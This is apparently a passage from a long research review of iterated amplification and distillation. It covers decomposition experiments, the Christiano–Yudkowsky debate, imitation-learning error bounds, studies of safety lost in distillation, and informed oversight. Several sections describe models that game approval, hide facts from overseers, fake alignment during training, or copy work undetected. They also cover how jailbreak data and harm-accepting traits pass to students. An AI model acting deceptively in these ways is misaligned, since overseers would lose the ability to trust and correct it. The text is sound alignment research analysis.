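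Accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting. A square or a cube needs one level, powers from 4 to 7 need two, and powers from 32 to 63 need five. At each level, the group was slightly less accurate than a single copy was one level down, because each of the group's answers depended on several copies being right. If each copy gets sixth powers right 99% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, H will get σ^13 right about 98% of the time. The model was also a little less accurate than the group it was learning from, but it still learned the tasks.

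The rule for shortest paths divides a question into smaller ones, but it also lets the group improve on the model's first guess when the question has not become any smaller, much as tree search does in AlphaGo Zero. To find the first step from x to y, the decomposer asks the model for one candidate and gets a second by asking again or picking a random neighbour of x. It checks that both candidates are next to x and, if they are, asks for their distances to y and keeps the one closer to y. If the answers are inconsistent, the decomposer can return a question mark.

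Christiano and colleagues write that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The experiments also don't show that a model could learn to imitate the messy ways people would split such tasks. The researchers chose problems with known solutions so that they could measure the results, but IDA is meant for problems whose results nobody can measure. The researchers also picked training questions that already covered the subquestions. A developer training a model to compare transport designs would have to think to include questions about interest rates and waiting times too.

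OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), by Christiano and Dario Amodei, assumes that a person can identify clear smaller components of any piece of the task and can do very small pieces unaided. For example, someone defending a computer network could split the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. At the bottom of the tree, a person would judge whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The question about interactions is the hardest to delegate, because answering it requires knowing a good deal about both kinds of attack. A permutation has no such part, because one copy needs only a single number from another.

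### Whether people can split real problems

Ought, a research organisation, set out to test these assumptions with people. Factored cognition is the general name for breaking thought into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question about a field of physics you have never heard of, which is too little time to learn the field. Now suppose you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have fifteen minutes each but run so fast that you see their answers immediately. If each copy can delegate to 100 more copies, over 2,500 hours of work can go into your fifteen minutes.

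The tasks have to be small because developers can collect many ten-minute samples of someone's work but very few ten-year ones. Ought wanted to train machine-learning systems on how people deliberate, and the only concrete method it knew was to record people taking explicit steps in narrow contexts.

Ought (2018) was developing two web apps for its experiments. In Mosaic, participants asked and answered questions in a tree, much as in HCH. Relay had no tree, so that Ought could see what strategies people came up with by themselves. Volunteers took turns at problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and code editor, then handed over to someone who had not seen any of the work.

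Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers in the relay spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved only four, though one player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for each. The longest chain had 41 players, who made substantial progress but never found a mistake in one line of the code. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the program in ten minutes. One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document, and made the most progress when the notes contained a clear next step that required no understanding of the whole, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

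These results count only weakly against factored cognition. The organisers did not rigorously compare the players with people working alone, the players had little practice, and many of the problems got only a few turns. The players also had no copies to delegate to, and worked in a line instead of a tree. But any division of work must overcome the difficulty they had. Someone has to prepare tasks that another person can understand and finish in the time available, and this can take more understanding than a person can gain in ten minutes.

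### Judging an argument one step at a time

By 2019, Ought had switched from splitting up the work to splitting up the evaluation of an expert's work. This suits versions of IDA in which the amplified system rewards a new model for good answers, because the group then only has to recognise a good answer, not produce one.

Ought (2020) tested the approach on film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, then built an argument for it from subclaims supported by short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review saw one step each and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

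The analysis covers 2,722 judgements and 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Without an argument, the judges could not tell true claims from false ones, and in a forced choice they guessed 20 of 51 claims correctly. With subclaims and quotations, the system accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. With quotations alone, accuracy was 65%.

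The researchers chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after they had the data, so the figure of 69% is less impressive than it sounds. Among rules for which more than 80% of the accepted claims were true, they picked the one that accepted the largest number of true claims. Two other rules they report were right 59% and 55% of the time on the same judgements. Ought calls the method brittle and says the results do not show whether adding subclaims made a significant difference. The judges disagreed widely about individual steps, and most tended to believe what they read, even when it was false.

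The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and one of them had graduated from college, but the evidence was scattered through a review about 5,000 characters long. The rebuttal could use only short quotations, and none was enough to correct the impression.

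Another argument claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached audiences around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. They did not establish that he was excited because of the politics, and in fact he was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed this gap, and the person writing the rebuttal couldn't point it out because no sentence in the review contains what the argument leaves out.

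Ought thought that larger trees and rebuttals in the writer's own words would help with both problems, but had not yet tried them. Some true claims also failed because there was too little space to support them. A reviewer may show that a film is innovative by describing its scenes for two paragraphs, without any single sentence that says so. H faces the same difficulty whenever the evidence lies in how the parts fit together, because a copy that sees only one part may answer honestly and carefully but miss what the parts show together.

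### The comparison with companies

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the answer was clear before anyone ran these experiments. Companies divide thinking between people every day, and in his experience they do it badly, although most of the people involved want to help. One of his examples is a contract written by a business owner, who knows what the deal is for, and a lawyer, who knows the law. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a much better one. People have had centuries and a strong financial incentive to close that gap, but have found no general way to do so. He presented the argument as a deliberately one-sided account of his intuitions.

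An engineer with similar doubts explained why design work is hard to divide. Ten people can design a better product than any one of them could, but only because they keep explaining things to each other until each understands much of what the others are doing. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change the software. Replacing the ten people with a hundred who each work a tenth as long would wreck the project, because nobody would know enough to notice such a solution.

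The comparison with companies is unfair to IDA in some ways. Economists attribute many inefficiencies in organisations to their members' differing interests, and copies of one model should not compete with one another. Developers can also find a good way to divide tasks and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train its employees one at a time. The contract example also sets too high a standard for a single round. The owner and the lawyer only need to write a better contract together than either could alone, and they probably do.

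Over many rounds, the group has to keep improving on its members. If some work can be done well only by a mind that holds all of it at once, that improvement will stop when the group reaches such work, however many copies H adds. Christiano would call this an obstruction, meaning a level of ability that no amount of amplification gets past. Wentworth's objection holds if even one type of task that matters is like this, so defenders need almost every difficult task to be divisible, though they can accept a lot of wasted work.

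The scheme can also tolerate only so much waste, because waste increases the computation needed for training. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano says that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make the scheme fail. The 2018 tasks took about twice as much computation as ordinary training, well below that level. The relay players appear to have been much less efficient than the 2018 systems.

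### Splitting questions for language models

A language model can both split a question and answer the parts, which makes experiments much cheaper than they are with people. EleutherAI, a research collective, used decomposition to get GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, through arithmetic tasks that it otherwise failed. The researchers chose arithmetic partly because examples are easy to generate and partly because GPT-3 was so bad at it. They offered the results as preliminary evidence that factored cognition could work in real models. The experiment shows that splitting a task can extend what a model does, but it provides little evidence about tasks that don't divide neatly, as arithmetic and permutations do.

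Science questions are a harder test. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought worked on these in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), using language models that answered in separate steps. They compare two ways for a model to reason. It can go straight from question to answer, with the reasoning hidden inside the network, or it can work through smaller tasks whose results people can read. Reading these results helps people understand and supervise the system, but the researchers say the step-by-step approach may need extra tools and support to remain competitive.

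This affects safety as well as performance, because every developer would have a reason to split tasks if doing so made a model both easier to supervise and more capable. If a single model does better when it is given the whole problem, developers have to give up some performance for easier supervision. Both studies used models much weaker than those of 2026, so they don't establish how well current models divide work. Stronger models could split questions more sensibly, but they also have less need to, because a single copy can handle more of the problem at once.

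### Why aligned parts may not make an aligned whole

Yudkowsky's objection that aligned parts need not make an aligned whole applies even to a group that divides its work perfectly. He explains it with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. A person who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating symbols. To anyone outside, the room holds a sensible conversation in Chinese. Searle argued that the room understands no Chinese, because the person inside doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese, but then the person has no influence over what it does. If the room orders dinner in Chinese, the person's taste in food doesn't affect the order.

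When Yudkowsky asked what a large amplified system would look like before distillation, Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass each other's phone numbers around, none of them understanding what the whole system is doing. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Even if the people in it are kind, honest and allowed to break the rules whenever they see fit, they can't prevent a harmful plan if none of them can tell that it exists.

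Yudkowsky asked Christiano to explain how such a group could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. The method uses information about how the slope of the error changes, without computing the full table of second derivatives (the Hessian), which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. Yudkowsky chose it because he knew of no everyday comparison that would let someone use it without understanding calculus. His one-day workers are intelligent, but they start the day knowing only arithmetic and can understand algebra by evening. He couldn't see how they would reach the invention except in the way an immortal dog might be trained to operate a computer, by carrying out the steps of a larger intelligence that they did not understand.

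Christiano replied that the obvious way to settle the question would be to run the experiment, though inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He thought amplification could do things that seemed to him even harder, and wanted to know which tasks Yudkowsky would accept as a test. The example is now dated, because a present-day language model can explain Hessian-free optimisation without help. The same difficulty will return once a task is too hard for any single copy to understand.

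Any computer program can be divided into steps simple enough for a transistor to perform, so a group of people could reproduce anything a computer does by carrying out those steps by hand. But they couldn't apply their values to the work, because they wouldn't understand what their steps were for. Amplification needs pieces that are small enough for one copy to do and large enough for it to understand what it is contributing to. The evidence on decomposition therefore matters for alignment as well as for ability, because if people can divide a task only into steps that mean nothing to those who perform them, H can't rely on their good intentions.

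Christiano's defence, that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, helps only if the group can become more capable without them. Yudkowsky's example of such a pressure is a search that tries a huge number of options and keeps whatever the group's members approve of most. If the search is much more intelligent than the members, he expects it to find ways of manipulating them into approving. Christiano agreed that this would put them "back to square one", so both think amplification fails if the group needs such a search to become more capable. They disagree about whether the group needs one, and Christiano saw this as a disagreement about whether cognitive work can be decomposed. He hoped to find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and then test them.

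A tree of copies can carry out a search that nobody set up. Wentworth describes a copy deep in the tree that ignores its question and reports that H, the person at the top, urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive enough, each copy above passes it up. In a tree of a million copies, if one in a thousand produces such a message, the copies above them have a thousand messages to choose from. The ones that reach H will be the most persuasive, whether or not they are true. Even if every copy is honest, the group will have selected for something that misleads its user.

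This argument fits Christiano's account, since the pressure is specific and H can try to remove it. H could require copies to answer only the question they received, or have them test claims by experiment wherever possible. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about a group that could run experiments. But as the tree grows, the pressure becomes stronger and harder to notice. It also threatens the narrow form of corrigibility that the induction needs, because the copies can mislead people without any of them choosing an action for that purpose.

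### The Go player with no score

Yudkowsky's other example concerns what the group is improving towards. He imagines a neural network that plays Go and chooses slightly better moves if it runs for longer but, unlike AlphaGo Zero, does not learn from who won. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first one reaches after 100 steps. They then run the second network for another 200 steps and train a third to jump to the result. The final network's moves may not be aimed at winning, even though the first network's were.

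But suppose the original network stops improving at some point, however long it runs. The process never compares its moves with the results of real games, so nothing corrects it. Its only measure of how well it is playing is the set of evaluations it settles on, which may be wrong, and each new network just reaches those evaluations faster. Yudkowsky concludes that amplification can work only if whatever is being amplified could become very intelligent just by continuing to think.

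Christiano agrees that amplification works no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He doesn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects that even people who each have only a short time will eventually reach good enough answers to the questions we face. Yudkowsky is fairly comfortable with that when the people live long lives, and believes a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things, though it might still go wrong. But Christiano's plan gives each simulated person only a day, because developers could not collect enough examples of people working for a month. Yudkowsky also understands that the first copies would be less intelligent than an average person, and he is not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

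The 2018 experiments do not test this objection, even though their models were trained without correct answers to the questions they were learning. The rule for splitting a permutation is a theorem, so if the copies answer their parts correctly, the group's answer must be correct. The lookups at the bottom of the tree come straight from the data. H has no such theorem for comparing transport systems. A better estimate of the construction costs helps only if H gives it the right weight, and the model learns H's weighting too.

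## Distillation: how faithful the new model is

The group Amplify(H, A[n]) may be more capable than A[n] and still have the property that H wants to preserve, but it is too slow and expensive for everyday work. Distillation replaces it with one fast model, A[n+1]. The replacement is faithful if A[n+1] also has the preserved property and has no aims that the group lacked. Training measures how closely the new model's answers match the group's, or how highly the group rates them, on tasks that the developers chose. It does not measure whether A[n+1] meets either condition for faithfulness.

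### Three ways to train the new model

The new model can copy the group's answers, or it can write its own answers and have the group correct or score them. In the formulas below, O is the overseer Amplify(H, A[n]), and S is the student, which becomes A[n+1]. S writes an answer y to a task x one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the task and the answer so far.

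Copying the group's answers is ordinary supervised learning, as in the 2018 experiments:

```
Minimise, on average over tasks x and answers y written by O:

    sum over positions l of   -log S(y_l | x, y_1 ... y_(l-1))
```

Researchers call this off-policy training, because S learns from text that another policy produced. The sum is small when S would probably have written each token that O wrote. The sum doesn't measure what S does after its own mistakes. If O never counts a client's rent twice in a budget, the training text won't show how O would correct that error.

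On-policy training fills this gap. S writes the answer, and O gives its own probabilities for the next token at each point:

```
Minimise, on average over tasks x and answers y written by S:

    sum over positions l of   KL( S's probabilities || O's probabilities )

where   KL(p || q) = sum over tokens v of   p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )
```

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used this loss to transfer safe behaviour from one language model to another. The formula is called the reverse divergence when the student's probabilities come first and the forward divergence when the teacher's do. The researchers used the forward divergence for off-policy training.

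The order matters for safety. Suppose O takes an unacceptable action 0.01% of the time and S takes it 1% of the time. The forward divergence is then about 0.009 and the reverse divergence about 0.036, so the reverse version penalizes S's unacceptable actions almost four times as heavily. *PolicyAlign* (2026), which describes a safety-training method, uses the reverse version for this reason. A safe student doesn't need to cover every answer its teacher might give, but it must not assign probability to answers that break the rules.

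On-policy training is harder to apply to IDA than to a pair of language models, because a person can't state a probability for every possible next word. Developers could use a model of H instead, like the H' of the 2018 experiments, but S would then learn that model's mistakes too.

In reinforcement learning, O only has to score the finished answer:

```
Maximise, on average over tasks x and answers y written by S:

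    r(x, y),   the score that O gives to the answer
```

The formula doesn't refer to what O would have done, so S may use methods that O would never use, as long as O gives the result a high score.

All three formulas depend only on answers and average over the training tasks, so they don't constrain what S does on other tasks or how it arrives at its answers.

### Why imitation looks safer than reward

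With imitation, O chooses its own answer without being influenced by S's. When S is trained on reward instead, O judges the answer after reading it, so S can raise its score either by improving the answer or by making O think better of it. If the task is to recommend a hotel, an imitator names the one O would have chosen. A model that maximises O's score picks the combination of hotel and description that O will rate highest, and that description might leave out a building site next door.

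Hubinger calls the reward version approval-based amplification and shows that repeating it leads to a tree in which people alternate with models, whereas repeated imitation leads to HCH, a tree made up only of people. Each model in the mixed tree maximises the approval of a person who consults an earlier model, which itself maximised somebody's approval. To show that this tree is safe, one would have to analyse the behaviour of many such models, each with a different judge to satisfy. Hubinger thinks a guarantee of safety would be quite difficult to obtain, because the models may game their scores. The training also directly rewards fooling H, so it could make a model more likely to hide facts or disguise its own workings.

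Reward has advantages that make it hard to give up. People are often better at recognising a good idea than at producing one, so a model trained on approval might come up with arguments that no person would have thought of. It might also give H more useful help in overseeing the next model. But some convincing ideas are worthless. Developers will notice the ones that fail quickly, but approval training will look better than it is if the failures take years to appear.

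Hubinger mentions a compromise in which H scores an answer by how close it is to the one H would have given before seeing it. This can lead back to HCH, but it gives up most of the benefit of letting the model produce answers H wouldn't have expected. Since Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications will need rewards, developers can't assume that the safer-looking method will always be available.

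### What an average leaves out

S can imitate the overseer with a low average loss and still not be faithful. Suppose S gives the overseer's answer on all but one input in 100,000, an accuracy of 99.999%. In ten million queries, it will depart from the overseer about 100 times. At the same accuracy, those 100 errors could be clumsy emails, which would be a nuisance, or payments to the wrong account, which could ruin people.

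Tests on random queries can easily miss such failures. A test of 100,000 queries has a 37% chance of containing none, and a test needs about 300,000 queries to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. The testers must also recognise the failure. If S goes wrong only with accounts of more than a million dollars, and no test account is that large, more tests of the same kind won't reveal the failure.

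Rare failures also have little effect on training. If S gives the overseer's action a probability of one in a thousand on the rare input, the loss on that input rises by about 7, but the average loss rises by only 0.00007. A slight improvement in how S writes emails could lower the average by more than that.

Amplification makes rare failures more common per task because a group calls the model many times. If H's next group makes 1,000 calls per task, roughly one task in a hundred will include a departure.

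### Mistakes within one long task

These figures treat each query as separate, but in a long task, one mistake changes the situation the model faces next. An assistant that books a flight to the wrong city must then choose a hotel and a taxi for a trip its overseer would not have planned. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage this can do.

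Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the student chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the situations the expert encounters. The student's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case, the student never recovers and incurs the maximum loss on all T − t + 1 remaining steps. Multiplying this loss by its probability and summing over every t gives an expected total of no more than about T²ε.

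With T = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the limit is 100² × 0.0001 = 1, or one step lost per task. The short argument gives about half that, since about 1% of tasks contain a mistake and each of those loses about 50 steps on average. For a 1,000-step task with the same ε, the limit rises to 100.

On-policy correction can lower the limit. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, measured ε in the situations that the student itself gets into. They also defined u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The student's extra cost is then at most uTε:

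| | Where developers measure ε | Limit on extra cost | With T = 100, ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | The expert's situations | T²ε | 1 |
| On-policy, mistakes easy to repair (u = 1) | The student's situations | Tε | 0.01 |
| On-policy, mistakes impossible to repair (u = T) | The student's situations | T²ε | 1 |

The proof compares a run in which the student acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest with a run in which the student acts for one more step. The two runs differ only if the student chooses wrongly at that extra step, and then by at most u. It takes T such changes to go from the expert acting throughout to the student acting throughout, so the total difference is at most uTε.

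In their training method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the student acts, and the expert says what it would have done in each situation that came up. The student is then trained again with these answers added to the training data. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. In IDA, H and the copies could serve as the expert, but they would have to make a slow group decision for every correction.

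The lower limit requires the student to match the expert in the situations the student itself gets into, which are sometimes strange. It also depends on how well the expert can recover from mistakes. A wrong calendar entry takes a moment to fix, but nobody can take back a client's medical records after the assistant has sent them to a stranger. The formulas also cap the loss from any single step at 1, so they describe a gradual decline in performance well but don't protect anyone from one disastrous choice.

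### Exact and inexact copies

A perfect copy would avoid all of these problems, which is why the scheme interested Yudkowsky. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he writes that an exact imitation of a person has exactly that person's alignment. If developers would trust Christiano with great power, they could also trust an exact imitation of him. The same reasoning would not apply to a model that had learned to maximise his approval.

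Exact imitation would also solve what Yudkowsky calls the X-and-only-X problem, which is that training can verify that a system does X, but not that it was optimised for X and nothing else. His Rubik's Cube program was an example. A team that doesn't care about safety can simply optimise a system to pass a test for X, but a careful team also has to rule out every hidden extra, and no simple loss function does that. Exact imitation would avoid the problem because a perfect copy of a person has no hidden extras beyond the person's own. Yudkowsky thought it very plausible that difficulties like X-and-only-X would together add two years to a safe project.

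But Yudkowsky's objection to a perfect A[0] applies here too. He can't see how a learner could imitate exactly without already being a superintelligence, and the scheme can't make this learner safe, because it needs the learner in order to start. Other groups might also build dangerous AI in the time it took to develop such a learner.

A less powerful learner is enough to make a less exact copy, but then the guarantee depends on how the copy differs from the original. Yudkowsky asks what measure of distance makes the copy "near" the original. If it is near only in that its outputs differ by small amounts, he expects the guarantee to disappear quickly when something intelligent chooses those differences. The losses above measure roughly this kind of distance, an average difference between probabilities.

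He writes D for the amount of imperfection that a scheme allows. A[0] is then a D-imitation of H, and A[1], which imitates a group containing imperfect imitations, is a DD-imitation. He would start to take a practical interest in the scheme if he believed all of the following:

- Developers can build AIs capable of learning D-imitations and DD-imitations before somebody else's unaligned AI ends the world.
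- Both kinds of imitation reliably keep the goodness of the people they imitate.
- Groups of D-imitations are capable enough for a "pivotal act", a feat large enough to change how the arrival of powerful AI turns out. The members' alignment must make the whole group aligned, and DD-imitations must preserve this.
- Developers can either trust one powerful AI to imitate faithfully or get faithful imitations out of many AIs that they mostly distrust. They must be able to do the latter with perhaps 100 vetted people, and at a cost closer to 20 times the normal computation than a million times.

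Yudkowsky asks why developers who could trust one powerful AI to imitate faithfully wouldn't use the same method to align a powerful AI directly. The alternative, based on an idea Christiano had once suggested to him, is to train a million different predictors in the hope that at least one has no goal except to predict accurately. Wherever the predictors disagreed, developers would check with a real person and discard those that had predicted badly. Yudkowsky estimated that removing the dishonest ones would take about 14 million samples, each a day of somebody's thinking. Christiano guessed that a few samples per bad predictor would be enough, but agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal. He had already become pessimistic about this approach for other reasons.

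Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would get around the X-and-only-X problem, but he didn't think it was plausible and said his approach didn't rely on it. He relies on the more capable overseer to detect unwanted aims, and on developers to find the situations in which a model is most likely to fail. He wrote that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

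This weakens the third premise of the induction as supporters usually present it. Even on Christiano's view, imitation training alone doesn't make A[n+1] aligned. It produces a candidate that makes fewer dangerous mistakes than a reward-trained model might, but that somebody still has to check. Neither he nor Yudkowsky gives a figure for how fast alignment declines as imitation gets worse.

### The same answers for different reasons

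A student can match its overseer on every training task and still have different aims. Hubinger draws here on *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper he co-wrote. It argues that training can produce a model that itself searches for actions that score well by some internal objective. Training selects the model for its answers, so this objective only has to produce good answers during training.

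Suppose O always books the cheapest flight that gets a client to a meeting on time. S might learn to do what O would do, or it might learn to minimise spending. If the cheapest flight arrives on time in every training task, both aims produce the same bookings and the same loss, so training does not favour either. They differ only when the cheapest flight arrives late. Hubinger thinks developers could quite plausibly catch a substitute aim like this.

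Hubinger is much less confident about deception. A model with an unrelated aim might understand that it is in training and copy O because any other behaviour would lead the developers to change it. Its answers would be perfect until it had a good opportunity to act differently. He thinks it could be very hard to build inspection tools that work against a model trying to trick them.

Imitation has a further weakness in IDA, because the group that S imitates may contain the current version of S. If S optimizes for how well it will predict the group in future, it can make the group easier to predict. Hubinger notes that such a model might give simpler and less useful replies to H's subquestions, because H's final answers would then be simpler too. This would lower the loss but make the group worse. To prevent this, he wants models to be myopic, meaning that each chooses its output by a fixed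 standard, such as closeness to HCH, rather than by the output's consequences.

Researchers disagree about how often training produces different aims. Yudkowsky points to evolution, which selected our ancestors only for spreading their genes but produced people with hundreds of other goals. Christiano replied in the comments on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* that no one was steering evolution to avoid this, whereas developers can deliberately train a model on cases where the intended aim and its likely substitutes lead to different actions. They can also use an overseer that is nearly as intelligent as the model, or more intelligent. He also thinks that training for corrigibility is more like breeding animals for docility than like breeding them to want one precise thing. His argument gives good reason to expect fewer accidental substitutes, but it is less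 reassuring about a model that can already predict which answers the developers want.

### Safety behaviour after one distillation

Experiments published in 2026 give some idea of how much survives a single distillation. They use single language models as teachers, not amplified groups, and they measure refusals and choices about harm. None tests the narrow form of corrigibility that the induction depends on. But refusing harmful requests is a simpler property, and if distillation often damages it, developers shouldn't expect corrigibility to survive by default.

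In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on a teacher's refusals directly. They gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, written to get past a model's safety training, and trained three smaller models on its answers. On a separate set of 3,150 such prompts, o1-mini gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time. The rate for one student, Gemma-2-2B, rose from 5.0% before distillation to 21.6% afterwards. Qwen3-8B's rose from 5.7% to 8.3%, and Llama-3-8B's from 12.5% to 13.9%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

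All three students were trained on a safer model's answers, but none became safer overall. The researchers suspect that one main cause was o1-mini's more nuanced answers, which discussed sensitive subjects carefully instead of refusing. These made up about a third of the answers, and removing them reduced or reversed the damage. A capable overseer would probably give many such answers, and a student may learn from them to discuss sensitive subjects without learning the judgement behind them.

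Training on harmless material can do similar damage. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled larger models into smaller ones from the same three families, using a standard set of ordinary instructions. Their loss gave equal weight to reference answers and the teacher's probabilities. After training with the usual chat formatting, the Llama student complied with 39.75% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench test, up from 12.18%. Without the formatting markers, it complied with 29.81%. On another test, a Gemma student rose from 16.04% to 51.36% with the markers, but only to 19.18% without them.

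The researchers conclude that the student's format causes most of the harm. Their results are less clear, because when only the student used chat formatting, the Llama figure was 13.44%, close to its starting value. They also compare each student with the same model before distillation, not with its teacher, so the experiment measures what the student lost rather than how well it copied the teacher. Still, a formatting choice that most developers would consider minor had a large effect on safety.

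A distilled model may keep habits it had before distillation. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compares distilled students with the same models before distillation. When a student gave an unsafe answer, its token probabilities were closer to the earlier model's than when it gave a safe one. Developers who start A[n+1] from an existing language model therefore have to consider that model's habits as well as the overseer's.

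The best results come from on-policy training. Shang and colleagues used a small teacher whose developers had built safety into its original training data, and a student of the same size with ordinary original training. They then trained every model a little further on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests before and after:

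| Model | Before the mathematics | After |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Student, on-policy distillation | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| Student, off-policy distillation | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Student, ordinary safety training without distillation | 2.58% | 14.16% |

Before the mathematics training, the two distilled students looked almost the same as the teacher. Afterwards, the off-policy student complied about nineteen times as often as the teacher, and the on-policy student about six times as often. The students had copied the teacher's behaviour without fully copying whatever made it stable. When at least 20% of the later training data was harmful, the on-policy student lost its advantage over ordinary safety training, while the teacher stayed much safer.

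The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on the student's own answers, because the two methods also used different divergences. The study used only one safety-trained teacher, which was much weaker than its students on general tests, whereas in IDA the overseer is stronger than the student. But the result agrees with the theory of Ross and colleagues, and it is a reason for developers to prefer on-policy training where it is practical.

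Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people for the sake of its objectives and another to avoid such harm. They used these copies as teachers, training each student on one teacher's correct answers to science and general reasoning questions. They then gave the students invented workplace decisions in which reaching a goal would put people at risk. A Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm in 58.7% of cases after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 31.0% after learning from the harm-accepting one, though the two students were about equally good at the questions. In subliminal learning, a related phenomenon, a student picks up a teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to it, most reliably when both started from the same base model.

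The effect was weaker with Mistral teachers, and the students' refusals of plainly harmful requests didn't follow their teachers' in any consistent way. The effect also appeared in on-policy training, where the students never saw text written by the teachers. In that setting, the figures for the Qwen student were 35.8% and 28.4%.

For IDA, this could help or hurt. H's care for the client might reach A[n+1] through tasks that have nothing to do with care. A flaw in A[n] might reach it in the same way, through correct answers that no reviewer would object to. Tang and Yen traced part of the effect to about 2% of the tokens, those where the two teachers would have chosen different words. Leaving these out of training narrowed the gap between the Qwen students from 27.7 percentage points to 19.6. Having another model paraphrase the answers didn't remove the effect, and neither did safety training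 after distillation. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, made students avoid harm more often, but those with a harm-accepting teacher still did so less often than those with an unmodified teacher. Supervised safety fine-tuning made matters much worse. The Qwen student with the unmodified teacher avoided harm in 46% of cases before it and 3% after.

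## Checking the new model before using it

A[n+1] can reach a very low training loss and still have an aim that the group, Amplify(H, A[n]), lacked, so the group needs to check it before it becomes H's next assistant. The group does this because it should be more capable than A[n+1], whereas H alone would soon be unable to follow the model's work. The group studies what A[n+1] does, including in situations that never came up in training, and how it arrives at its answers. If the group finds that the model would mislead its user or make itself harder to correct, the developers should not start the next round.

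### Seeing what the model knew

An overseer can be smarter than a model and still misjudge it. Suppose developers train a model to write original stories, and it copies one from an obscure novel. The overseer may be a much better critic, but the model only had to know that one novel to copy it, and the overseer would have to search every novel in the library to catch the copying.

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, states the problem formally. A strong overseer B gives each action y of a weaker agent A the score B(y), but B's goal is to maximise U(y), the action's real value. An agent that maximises the score serves that goal only if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means that A can't predict where the score will be wrong. The model in the example can predict that its story will score too highly because it has information about where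 the story came from.

Christiano uses the term "informed oversight" for closing this gap by giving the overseer enough insight into the model's thinking to notice what the model noticed. If the model looks things up in an external memory, the overseer can read a log of what it looked at. But if the model memorised the novel in training, the source is hidden in its weights. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano suggests that the model could share weights with a second model that explains its actions, which would give the explainer access to much of the information behind each action. The overseer would still have to reward the explainer for good explanations, and a false explanation might sound as good as a true one. An entry on the forum LessWrong, *informed oversight*, points out that any such method requires the overseer to understand something about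 how the model's mind is built.

William Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposed a way to deter a model from misbehaving even if its overseer would usually miss it. In one example, the model could copy from any book in a library of a million, and the overseer is given one of those books at random. If the model copied from one book, the overseer has a one-in-a-million chance of catching it, so the penalty must be more than a million times the gain to make copying not worthwhile. The method requires a list of hints, in this case the books, that always includes one that would reveal the misbehaviour. The model must also understand how the penalty works, because a model that learned only from the rewards it received would probably finish training without ever being penalised.

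How much the overseer needs to know is the subject of Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality*. He wants an overseer that is better informed than any particular simpler computation, a property he calls ascription universality. The comparison covers whatever beliefs one could reasonably ascribe to the computation from its code and behaviour, so a model can't escape it by keeping quiet. Rohin Shah summarised why this would be enough:

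```
Reward for action a:          r(a) = E[U(a)], the value the overseer expects a to have
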